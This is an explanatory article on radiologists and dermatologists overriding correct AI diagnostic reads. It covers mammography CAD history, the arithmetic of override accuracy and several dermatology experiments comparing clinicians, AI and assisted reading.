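# Radiologists and dermatologists overriding correct AI reads in diagnostic imaging

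## How images are read with AI, and what counts as an override

Radiologists read images of the inside of the body, such as mammograms, chest X-rays and scans. Dermatologists examine the skin, often through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope or from a photograph. Both increasingly use AI software trained on large collections of labelled images to recognise disease. Usually the clinician sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's read. It is sound if the AI was wrong and mistaken otherwise.

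The case for keeping a clinician involved is largely that they may catch and override the software's errors. But clinicians also override correct reads, which is partly why the AI alone did better in several experiments than clinicians who could see its output. In other experiments, clinicians with AI did best.

### What the clinician decides and what the AI returns

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually decides whether certain abnormalities are present, and the image alone may not be enough to tell. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, and cancer is more likely without one. In screening mammography, the women have no symptoms, and the reader decides only whether to call each woman back for further tests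 (a recall). A dermatologist looking at a mole tries to identify it, or at least to decide whether it is suspicious enough to remove and send to a pathologist.

AI systems differ in what they return. The chest X-ray model in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues uses only the image, not the patient's history, and gives a probability for each finding. Google's mammography system, tested in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), scores suspicious areas on the four standard views and assigns the woman the highest of those scores. Readers see a verdict and boxes around the suspicious areas, but no scores. Skin-lesion systems commonly return a diagnosis, or several with a probability for each.

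A verdict of "recall" can be compared directly with what the clinician did, but a probability of 30% can be compared only after someone sets the operating point, the score above which the output counts as positive. For the Google system, the developer chose an operating point for each of two British screening centres, using 10,000 cases from each and balancing missed cancers, false alarms and the extra work that disagreements would cause.

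### The basic measures

The counts below come from *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which followed 99,013 screens for two years.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 704 | 2,858 | 3,562 |
| Not recalled | 162 | 95,289 | 95,451 |
| Total | 866 | 98,147 | 99,013 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, here 704 of 866, or 81%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, here 95,289 of 98,147, or 97%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that prove to be disease, here 704 of 3,562, or about 20%, so about four in five recalled women did not have cancer. Overall accuracy was 97%, but calling every woman healthy without looking at her images would have scored 99%, so sensitivity and specificity have to be looked at separately when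 disease is this rare.

Lowering the operating point raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Plotting the two at every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, measures how well the scores separate diseased from healthy cases. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

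Clinicians have operating points too. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, asked 21 Dutch screening radiologists to record a suspicion score for each mammogram during their ordinary work. Over 40,829 readings, their AUC was 0.91 and they called 2.26% of examinations abnormal. On the estimated curve, raising that rate by one percentage point would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, and lowering it by one point would find 0.65 fewer. A clinician and an AI may rank cases identically but use different thresholds for calling one abnormal, so the clinician can override the AI without seeing anything different in the image.

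### Double reading and arbitration

Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* notes that European guidelines suggest consensus or arbitration after the two reads, to decide whether a flagged woman is recalled. Swedish studies call this step consensus discussion. Local rules differ. In the Netherlands, the second reader may look again knowing the first reader's decision, the two may seek agreement, or a third reader may decide. In Australia, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a third, highly experienced reader resolves disagreements. Of the two British centres that Warren and colleagues studied, one arbitrated only disagreements and the other arbitrated every case that either reader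 wanted to recall.

Some cancers are found only after a negative screen. A woman or her doctor finds an interval cancer through symptoms before the next screen is due. A next-round cancer is found at the next screen, three years later in Britain and two in the Netherlands. Neither is necessarily a reader's mistake, because some of these tumours started growing after the negative screen. Reviewers who know about the cancer can see 20–25% of interval cancers when they re-examine the earlier images.

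Arbitration exists mainly to cut false alarms. In the human-only arm of the British study, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have given a specificity of 91.3%. Arbitration raised it to 96.5% but lowered sensitivity from 55.7% to 48.0%, measured against all cancers diagnosed within 39 months. If an AI replaces the second reader, the arbitrators are the ones who can override it, and they have another human's opinion in front of them when they do.

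### Three arms, of which studies often report two

A complete experiment has three arms: the clinician alone, the AI alone, and assisted reading, in which the clinician decides after seeing the AI's output. Comparing assisted reading with the clinician alone shows whether the AI helped the clinician. The AI-alone arm is needed to show whether the clinician improved on the AI. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, readers did better with AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still, which the study would have missed without an AI-alone arm.

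Many studies have no AI-alone arm. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 cannot show whether overrides lowered accuracy. AI-alone comparisons are even rarer outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI from all fields and found that only 171 of 1,955 results included one.

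Across all 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people without it by about half a standard deviation. In the 171, people and AI together did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three authors, also reported a shortfall across 106 experiments, all with the three arms. These averages mix very different tasks, and a shortfall does not by itself show that people made mistaken overrides, since they also lose accuracy by following wrong advice. Separating the two errors requires counting decisions case by case.

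What an override shows also depends on when the clinician sees the AI's output. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish sequential designs, where the person decides alone and may then revise after seeing the advice, from concurrent ones, where the person sees the advice from the start. A sequential design shows who changed their mind, but people may stick to their first answer. A concurrent design is closer to much real work, but an override then shows only that the final decision differs from the AI's read.

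### The arithmetic of overrides

For a yes-or-no read, every case falls into one of four groups. The AI is right or wrong, and the clinician follows it or overrides it. The AI alone is correct on the right reads that the clinician follows plus the right reads that the clinician overrides. Assisted reading is correct on the right reads that the clinician follows plus the *wrong* reads that the clinician overrides, because with only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one. Subtracting the first sum from the second gives an identity, with each term a share of all cases:

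**assisted accuracy = AI accuracy − mistaken overrides + sound overrides**

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. Clinicians override 90 of its correct reads and 40 of its wrong ones.

| | AI right (850) | AI wrong (150) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows | 760, final decision right | 110, final decision wrong |
| Clinician overrides | 90, final decision wrong | 40, final decision right |

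The final decision is right in 760 + 40 = 800 cases, so accuracy has fallen from 85% to 80% (85 − 9 + 4).

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. Here 40 of 130 were, or 31%. The clinicians rejected 27% of the AI's wrong reads and 11% of its right ones, so they were two and a half times as likely to reject a wrong read. Because right reads outnumbered wrong ones by 850 to 150, they would have had to be about 5.7 times as likely to do so just to break even. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be 19. Clinicians therefore need to be better at recognizing the AI's errors as the AI becomes more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues also derive a limit on how often people can override an AI without becoming less accurate than it is. The limit is twice the AI's error rate, or 30% of cases in this example, and it holds however well people choose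 which reads to override.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether asking prices for used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants mistakenly overrode the AI on 20.8% of all trials and correctly overrode it on 9.7%. Subtracting the mistaken overrides from the AI's 75% and adding the correct ones gives a final accuracy of 63.9%. The participants were not professional appraisers, so the size of this loss is weak evidence of how much accuracy radiologists lose through overrides.

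The identity needs a correction when there are more than two possible answers, because a dermatologist who rejects a wrong AI diagnosis may choose another wrong one. The dermatologist was right to reject the AI's answer, but the override doesn't improve accuracy. The last term should therefore count only overrides that reach the right diagnosis.

### When a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm

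Few people would weigh all errors equally in cancer diagnosis, as accuracy does. If one missed cancer counts as much as *k* false alarms, the share of overrides that must be correct to do more good than harm depends on the direction of the override. When a clinician dismisses a case the AI flagged, a correct override prevents a false alarm and a mistaken one misses a cancer, so more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of these overrides must be correct. When a clinician flags a case the AI cleared, a correct override catches a cancer and a mistaken one causes a false alarm, so only more than 1/(*k* + 1) must be correct. With *k* at 10, the two thresholds are 91% and 9%. Agarwal and colleagues apply the same logic to a single decision: a radiologist should act on a finding when the odds that it is present exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative.

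In the example of 1,000 cases, the overrides can therefore do more good than harm or more harm than good, even though accuracy falls to 80% either way. Suppose the 40 sound overrides caught cancers that the AI had cleared, and the 90 mistaken ones recalled healthy people. With *k* at 10, catching those cancers is equivalent to preventing 400 false alarms, which far outweighs the 90 that the clinicians caused. If instead the 90 mistaken overrides dismissed cancers and the 40 sound ones prevented false alarms, the clinicians did harm equivalent to 900 false alarms and prevented only 40.

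There is no agreed value for *k*, but the Dutch figures allow a rough estimate. If radiologists read one percentage point more scans as abnormal, they would raise about 33 false alarms for each extra cancer found. If they read one point fewer as abnormal, they would avoid about 14 false alarms for each extra cancer missed. Radiologists who are content with their current rate therefore act as if a missed cancer were as bad as somewhere between 14 and 33 false alarms. At that ratio, dismissing an AI's flags does more good than harm only if at least 93–97% of the dismissals are correct. This threshold is less demanding than it may seem, because most flags in screening are false alarms.

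### What counts as correct

An override counts as mistaken if it contradicts the study's reference standard, the result used as the right answer. The most reliable standard is biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope. But doctors take tissue only when something already looks suspicious. If an AI flags a mammogram and the readers dismiss the flag, no biopsy follows, and a study without further follow-up will count the dismissal as correct even if the woman has cancer.

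Years of follow-up correct much of this and substantially change measured sensitivity. In the British study, two human readers with arbitration caught 92.6% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but 48.0% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, including interval and next-round cancers. Long follow-up also makes some overrides look worse than they were, because a panel's dismissal of an AI flag counts as an error even if the tumour was not yet visible. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* therefore calculates sensitivity twice, once counting every interval cancer as missed and once counting as detected those whose earlier mammogram the strategy had selected for a closer look.

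Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so researchers rely on a panel of experts instead, as Agarwal and colleagues did with five chest radiologists. An override then counts as mistaken if it disagrees with the panel. If the AI detected something real that the experts could not see, it would be marked wrong, and the clinician who overruled it would be marked right.

Most studies also score reads by patient, so an AI's read can count as correct even if the AI did not locate the cancer correctly. Arbitrators dismissed the Google system's flags for 84 women who had cancer. In 36 of those women, the system had not marked the cancer correctly. These 36 dismissals would usually count as mistaken overrides, though the arbitrators may have been right about the spot they were shown.

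## 1998 to 2015: computer marks on mammograms that readers dismissed

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. It did not recommend whether to recall the woman, so dismissing a mark was a milder override than rejecting an AI's recommendation to recall her, though either could lead to a missed cancer.

### How CAD worked and how it spread

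Radiologists can miss a visible cancer by failing to notice the abnormality or by noticing it and judging it harmless. Computer-aided detection (CAD) was designed to reduce the first kind of miss. The most popular system, ImageChecker from R2 Technology, analysed digitised films and marked possible masses and calcifications (small calcium deposits). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing the marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. They were also not to drop a finding of their own because CAD had not marked it.

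*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that ImageChecker marked around 90% of cancers but made about two marks per case. In the test sets of one British trial, it left only 23–41% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked. Recalling every woman with a mark would have meant recalling most healthy women, so CAD was never a realistic option without radiologists to override it.

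Expectations were still high. Kunio Doi of the University of Chicago said CAD could cut the risk of missing a breast cancer by more than half, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD systems prove valuable as second readers in mammography*. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a 2000 study in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77%. Both estimates assumed that radiologists would act on correct marks.

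The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that by 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. They put the cost at over $400 million a year.

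### CAD in everyday screening

Early results from practice were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarises a study by Freer and Ulissey in which CAD raised the number of cancers detected by 19.5% and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists rejected 97.4% of the CAD marks.

Larger studies were less favourable. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that time. Specificity at those seven then fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth, while cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the CAD period included only 156 cancers, so the rise could have been due to chance. The team estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer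 found. *In CAD We Trust?* (Yeager, 2012) reports that a 2011 study of 1.6 million film mammograms also found lower specificity and no gain in detection.

These studies used film, and many of the radiologists in the first were new to CAD. Lehman and colleagues therefore compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities, and 3,159 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

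| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result. The extra false alarms seen in the film studies did not recur, but CAD still did not improve overall cancer detection. It was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts (1.2 per 1,000 with CAD, 0.9 without).

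Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it, at 83.3% against 89.6%. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup result. The study did not assign CAD at random, so radiologists may also have used it more for difficult mammograms.

Some studies favoured CAD. Gromet's group found that it raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a British randomised trial of 31,057 women, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with CAD detected cancers at nearly the same rate as two readers without it, a benefit where radiologists are scarce. But most American mammograms already had only one reader, so the question there was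 whether CAD helped that reader do better. Fenton, in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on Lehman's results, concluded that Congress should stop paying for it.

### What readers did with correct marks

Studies of everyday practice compare outcomes without following individual marks, so they cannot show whether CAD failed to mark the cancers that radiologists missed or marked them without changing the radiologists' decisions. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) tested this directly in *Clinically missed cancer*. They collected 300 film examinations. In 66, radiologists had missed a cancer in ordinary practice that was visible in retrospect. The other 234 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Eight radiologists read all 300 with and without CAD.

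With CAD, sensitivity rose by 9.9% in relative terms, from about 55% to 61%, and recalls rose by 12.1%. On average, each radiologist found 3.75 more cancers because of the marks. Each also passed over another 9.25 cancers that they had missed at first and CAD had correctly marked, according to Health Imaging's *AJR* article on the study. Readers therefore passed over 71% of the 13 correct marks that could have helped them, a figure that excludes cancers they had already found unaided. Had they accepted all 13, their sensitivity would have been roughly 74%.

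The marks had drawn readers' attention to the right place, so the dismissals were mostly errors of judgement, which CAD was not designed to prevent. An early account of the experiment, Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, reports that readers were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the cancer was visible in both views of the breast but CAD had marked it in only one. Such cancers are often subtle, and a radiologist may reasonably dismiss a mark that appears in only one view as noise. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks.

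The set was artificial because more than a fifth of the women had cancer, and radiologists had already missed every one of those cancers. The 71% therefore applies to cancers that are hard to spot and probably overstates how often radiologists would dismiss a mark on an obvious one. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* cites an experiment with a similar result for chest X-rays. CAD correctly marked early lung tumours that readers had not seen, and the readers dismissed 46 of the 59 marks.

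Readers may not have ignored the marks altogether. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the British trial, in which 50 readers had judged the same mammograms with and without CAD and done equally well on average. It used 2,889 paper reports on 59 cancers to trace which spots each reader had marked. A correct CAD mark made readers more likely to detect the cancer and recall the woman, especially if the reader was less accurate and the cancer subtle. False marks made readers more likely to mistake harmless features for cancer, and readers were less likely to notice cancers that CAD had not marked. These effects cancelled out in the trial's average. Similar effects may explain Lehman's flat results, although her data cannot show this.

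### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues focused on the last of these effects. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many that ImageChecker had failed to mark. Twenty readers from the British trial judged the cases with CAD, and 19 other readers judged them without it. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled a woman with cancer.

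| What CAD had done | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other spots (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The unmarked cancers were harder for all readers to detect, but much harder for those who could see that CAD had found nothing. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. With those removed, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the wholly unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two groups contained different readers and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

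Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because it had no mark. Both would be forms of automation bias, in which people give a machine's signal too much weight.

Radiologists had some reason to trust the absence of CAD marks while dismissing the marks themselves, because when software marks most mammograms, an unmarked one is more informative. As an example, assume that 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that CAD leaves 10% of cancers and 27% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked (27% was its specificity in this test set). A woman with at least one mark then has about a 10 in 1,000 chance of cancer, only slightly higher than before. For a woman with no marks, the chance falls to 3 in 1,000. The absence of marks was therefore fairly reassuring about an average woman, but it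 was a poor reason to discard something suspicious that the reader had already seen.

### Why dismissing marks was reasonable

If CAD marks 90% of the 8 cancers once each, it makes 7.2 correct marks per 1,000 women. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which CAD made 1.59 false marks per case, which comes to about 1,580 among the 992 healthy women. **So only about one mark in 220 is on a cancer.** A radiologist who dismissed every mark without looking would be right 99.5% of the time. That is above the 93–97% threshold derived from the Dutch recall figures, though the comparison is rough because the threshold applies to women, not marks.

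Even one in 220 overstates how often CAD helps, because the radiologist would have found most of those cancers anyway. Nishikawa told Yeager that a radiologist may miss one of the roughly four cancers found per 1,000 women, while CAD makes an estimated 2,000 false marks over the same 1,000 examinations. Radiologists are therefore right almost every time they dismiss a mark. Nishikawa's team pointed out that if radiologists recognise only a third of the helpful marks, they may have to read several thousand mammograms before CAD helps them.

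The 9.25 dismissals per reader were still mistakes. The odds justify doubt about a mark before the radiologist looks at the spot, but after that the image should count for more. Nishikawa's readers told the marks apart fairly well. They accepted 29% of the correct marks on cancers they had overlooked, while roughly 600 false marks came with about ten extra recalls per reader, or fewer than one for every 50 false marks. But false marks so outnumber helpful ones in real screening that readers who did equally well there would still raise roughly 70 to 115 false alarms for each extra cancer found, well above the Dutch range of 14 to 33. Accepting marks more readily would have found more cancers, but probably with more false alarms than most screening programmes would accept.

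The newer Google system that Warren and colleagues tested made only 0.12 false marks per negative case. With the other assumptions unchanged, that is about 119 false marks per 1,000 women, and about one mark in 18 is on a cancer. A reader who dismissed every mark without looking would be right about 94% of the time, which is within the 93–97% range rather than safely above it. Dismissing marks out of habit made sense with CAD, but with a recent AI it could lead readers to miss cancers.

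### Whether the habit outlived the software

Radiologists who spent years dismissing CAD marks may also dismiss marks from better software, but this is conjecture. The closest evidence is indirect. Readers in the 2004 experiment had learned how ImageChecker behaved in the earlier trial, where it missed roughly a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed 20 of 30. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before. Expectations about the software had persisted despite a large drop in its accuracy, at least for one session. Because these readers trusted the software too much after it became worse, the result lends only general support to the idea that distrust would persist after an improvement.

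The finding that less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct marks also fits the conjecture, but they may have been less sure of their own judgement. Habit probably doesn't fully explain why radiologists override recent AI. Only one of the 22 readers in the study by Warren and colleagues had used AI before, yet the readers still overruled some of the AI's correct flags, though some may have been familiar with CAD. A proper test would give the same modern AI to equally experienced radiologists, some with years of CAD use and some without, and count how many correct marks each group dismissed.

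## 2019 to 2026: dermatologists shown an AI diagnosis

AI for skin lesions usually names a disease, whereas a CAD mark only showed a radiologist where to look, so a dermatologist who overrides the AI is rejecting a diagnosis. Several studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's, and also scored the AI alone. Their results can show how many correct AI diagnoses clinicians rejected and how much accuracy they lost by doing so.

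### Melanoma or mole

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can look much like an ordinary mole. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) asked 12 dermatologists from nine German university hospitals to tell the two apart in 1,200 dermatoscope images of biopsied lesions. Each dermatologist judged a different set of 100 images, half melanomas and half moles, first without the AI. Later they judged the same images again while seeing their own earlier answer, the AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. They knew the AI had been right about 80% of the time in earlier tests.

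| | Dermatologists alone | Assisted reading | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 59.4% | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| Specificity | 70.6% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 73.6% | 81.9% |

All 12 dermatologists became more accurate with the AI, but on average they stayed eight points below the AI alone. Their assisted reads had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity than the AI, so the gap did not simply reflect a different trade-off between missed melanomas and false alarms.

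The dermatologists initially disagreed with the AI on 37 of every 100 images. The AI was right on 27 of those and the dermatologist on 10. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer 46% of the time when it was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong. That left about 15 mistaken overrides and 6 sound ones, and the difference between the two accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. Fewer than a third of the overrides were correct. The dermatologists were about twice as likely to reject a wrong read as a right one, but with an AI this accurate, they needed to be 4.5 times as likely for sound overrides to equal mistaken ones.

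The dermatologists' own confidence was a poor guide to which answers to keep. When the AI contradicted a dermatologist who was right, average confidence fell from 63% to 48%. When it contradicted one who was wrong, confidence also fell by about 15 points, from 61% to 46%. The AI's displayed confidence was a much better guide. In disagreements, it averaged 65% when the AI was right and 33% when it was wrong. The dermatologists made some use of it, since it averaged 63% when they switched and 54% when they did not. If they had given it more weight, they could probably have rejected fewer correct AI diagnoses and accepted fewer wrong ones.

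The test favoured the AI in some ways. Its training images came from the same public archive as the test images, and Maron and colleagues expect it to do worse on images from elsewhere. The dermatologists could not examine the patient or see a medical history. They also had to name the lesion, whereas in practice they can remove a mole they are unsure about without diagnosing it first.

### Seven diagnoses and three kinds of output

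*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger experiment, conducted online with 302 readers from 41 countries. They included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The readers judged 1,412 dermatoscope images in batches of 28, and each batch had four images of each of seven diagnoses. Pathology was the reference standard for about half of the lesions. Most of the others either had stayed unchanged for more than 18 months or were straightforward cases on which experts agreed.

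Readers gave an answer alone, then saw one kind of support and could change it. The same AI produced three kinds of output:

- a probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, from which readers had to draw their own conclusion

Only the list of disease probabilities improved accuracy, from 63.6% to 77.0%. A probability of malignancy may help someone decide whether to take a biopsy, but it doesn't identify which of several malignant or benign diseases the lesion is. Readers took more than three times as long to use the similar images as the list of probabilities, and they opened fewer images as the test went on. A correct AI read can therefore fail to help even when nobody distrusts it, if the output doesn't include the information the clinician needs.

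With the list of probabilities, readers were almost as accurate as the AI. The fairest figure for the AI alone is its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses, 77.7%, because each batch contained them in equal numbers. The figures for individual assisted readers do not show that good AI support makes diagnosis more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone, although Tschandl and colleagues conclude that it does, and *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026), a commentary, cites the study as a success for the partnership between clinicians and AI. The result that exceeded the AI's accuracy, 81.0% against 76.9% on a set of 600 images, came from statistically combining the AI's probabilities with the answers of groups of readers.

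A newer model gave a similar result. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed lesions from the same seven classes with and without PanDerm, a large model trained on skin images. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with PanDerm, which reached 81% alone.

### Who changed their minds

In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their initial diagnoses after seeing the AI's probabilities, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts changed fewer partly because they were right more often to begin with. But they also held on to diagnoses that the AI contradicted, especially if they had answered quickly, which the researchers took as a sign of confidence. When the AI's top diagnosis differed from theirs, experts switched 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they were not.

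This selectiveness seems to have helped them. Experts gained about 13 points from the AI on cases where they lacked confidence and nothing on the others, where they were usually right already. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not consult it at all. However, the most experienced group had only about 15 members, and dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study were almost as confident when wrong as when right. The advice may suit experts who are more confident when they are right, but it would be risky for anyone else.

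Readers usually kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's top choice only if the AI had ranked it second or third. They were more likely to switch to the AI's choice when the AI gave it a much higher probability than their own. A list of probabilities lets readers see the size of this gap, which a single diagnosis would not show.

Tschandl and colleagues also gave 155 readers some deliberately faulty AI outputs that assigned the highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis. These readers had gained a median of 9.5 points with the normal AI, but with the faulty one they lost a median of 6.3 points compared with their unaided answers. The loss affected every level of experience, including experts. Anyone who accepted every faulty diagnosis would have scored zero on those images, so the readers must have rejected most of the bad advice that contradicted a correct answer.

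### A simulated system that was right 84% of the time

The readers in these experiments used AI systems that were right about 80% of the time. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested how doctors would respond to a system far more accurate than themselves. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, who looked at 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. Most were rashes, such as eczema and Lyme disease, rather than possible cancers. The reference standard was the diagnosis given by the textbook, atlas or website that supplied the photograph, and dermatologists then checked that diagnosis by eye.

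Some doctors received suggestions from a real AI that was right on 47% of the images. For others, the researchers secretly corrected 65% of its errors, creating a simulated system that was right on 84%. None of the doctors knew how accurate their system was, though they learned the right answer after each image.

For the eight main diseases in Groh and colleagues' study, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time without AI and 36% with the real AI, which alone was right about 57% of the time. The simulated system, which alone was right about 83% of the time, raised dermatologists' accuracy by roughly another eight points, to about 44%. Primary-care physicians using the simulated system reached about 31%, four points above unaided dermatologists.

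Assisted dermatologists were about 39 percentage points less accurate than the AI advice they saw, so they must have mistakenly overridden it in at least that share of cases. At a minimum, dermatologists did not adopt nearly half of the correct suggestions as their leading diagnosis, and primary-care physicians did not adopt over 60%.

Doctors often hedged instead of rejecting the AI's suggestion outright, since they could add it to their list of possible diagnoses without putting it first. With the real AI, the share of dermatologists' lists that contained the right disease rose from 37% to 60%, a much larger gain than for the leading diagnosis. When the button for adopting the suggestion as the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often, and the accuracy of assisted dermatologists was 12 points lower. Some of that difference was probably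 due to the button order rather than considered medical judgement.

The comparison with 83% is also somewhat unfair to the doctors. The real AI chose among nine labels, eight of them the main diseases, while the doctors typed their answers freely without knowing which diseases might appear. Groh and colleagues declined to compare the AI directly with physicians for this reason. Even so, when a correct suggestion was on the screen, the doctors often did not rank it first.

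On 236 images the real and simulated systems made identical suggestions, but dermatologists accepted 47% of them from the more accurate system and 40% from the less accurate one. They had evidently learned from the feedback to trust the more accurate system more, though the adjustment was small considering how much better that system was.

When the AI was wrong, dermatologists and primary-care physicians in this experiment replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. Rejecting good advice hurt their accuracy far more than following bad advice did. In the study by Maron and colleagues, by contrast, wrong advice often misled dermatologists who had been right.

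### Patients in the clinic

All of these readers worked from images on a screen. In *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2022) made the comparison in two Korean hospitals, where trainees examined patients, took their histories and photographed the lesions. In 144 cases the trainees then saw three suggested diagnoses and a malignancy score from an AI. Pathology was the reference standard for all but five of these cases.

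The trainees' first choice was right in 46.5% of cases before they saw the AI's output and 58.3% afterwards. The AI's first choice was right in 53.5%, so the trainees did better with the AI than it did alone. Attending dermatologists, who worked without the AI, did best at 61.8%.

The trainees changed their first choice in 41 cases. In 29 they moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, and the totals imply that in the other 12 they abandoned a right one. Their final answers were correct in 84 cases and the AI's in 77, so the cases in which they replaced a wrong AI diagnosis with the right one outnumbered those in which they overrode a correct AI diagnosis by only seven. A second look may also account for part of the trainees' gain. In a control group, trainees who simply looked at the photographs again improved from 46.1% to 51.8%, although that improvement could have been due to chance.

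A randomised trial supports the finding that AI helps less experienced doctors. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms*, Han and colleagues (2022) assigned consecutive patients at one Korean hospital to doctors working with or without AI. The doctors were right in 53.9% of cases with AI and 43.8% without it, according to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026). Doctors with little dermatology training gained the most. This comparison does not show whether doctors were right more often than the AI when they overrode it.

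The most favourable result for clinicians comes from *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler and colleagues, 2023). During skin cancer checks at two centres, 22 dermatologists identified 228 suspicious lesions in 188 patients. They recorded how likely each lesion was to be malignant, then saw a commercial AI's score and could revise their judgement. The researchers used pathology to establish the diagnosis for 125 lesions. For the others, which were not removed, they relied on follow-up and expert consensus.

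| | Dermatologists alone | Assisted reading | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected (of 38) | 32 | 38 | 31 |
| False alarms (of 190 moles) | 53 | 31 | 21 |
| Accuracy | 74.1% | 86.4% | 87.7% |

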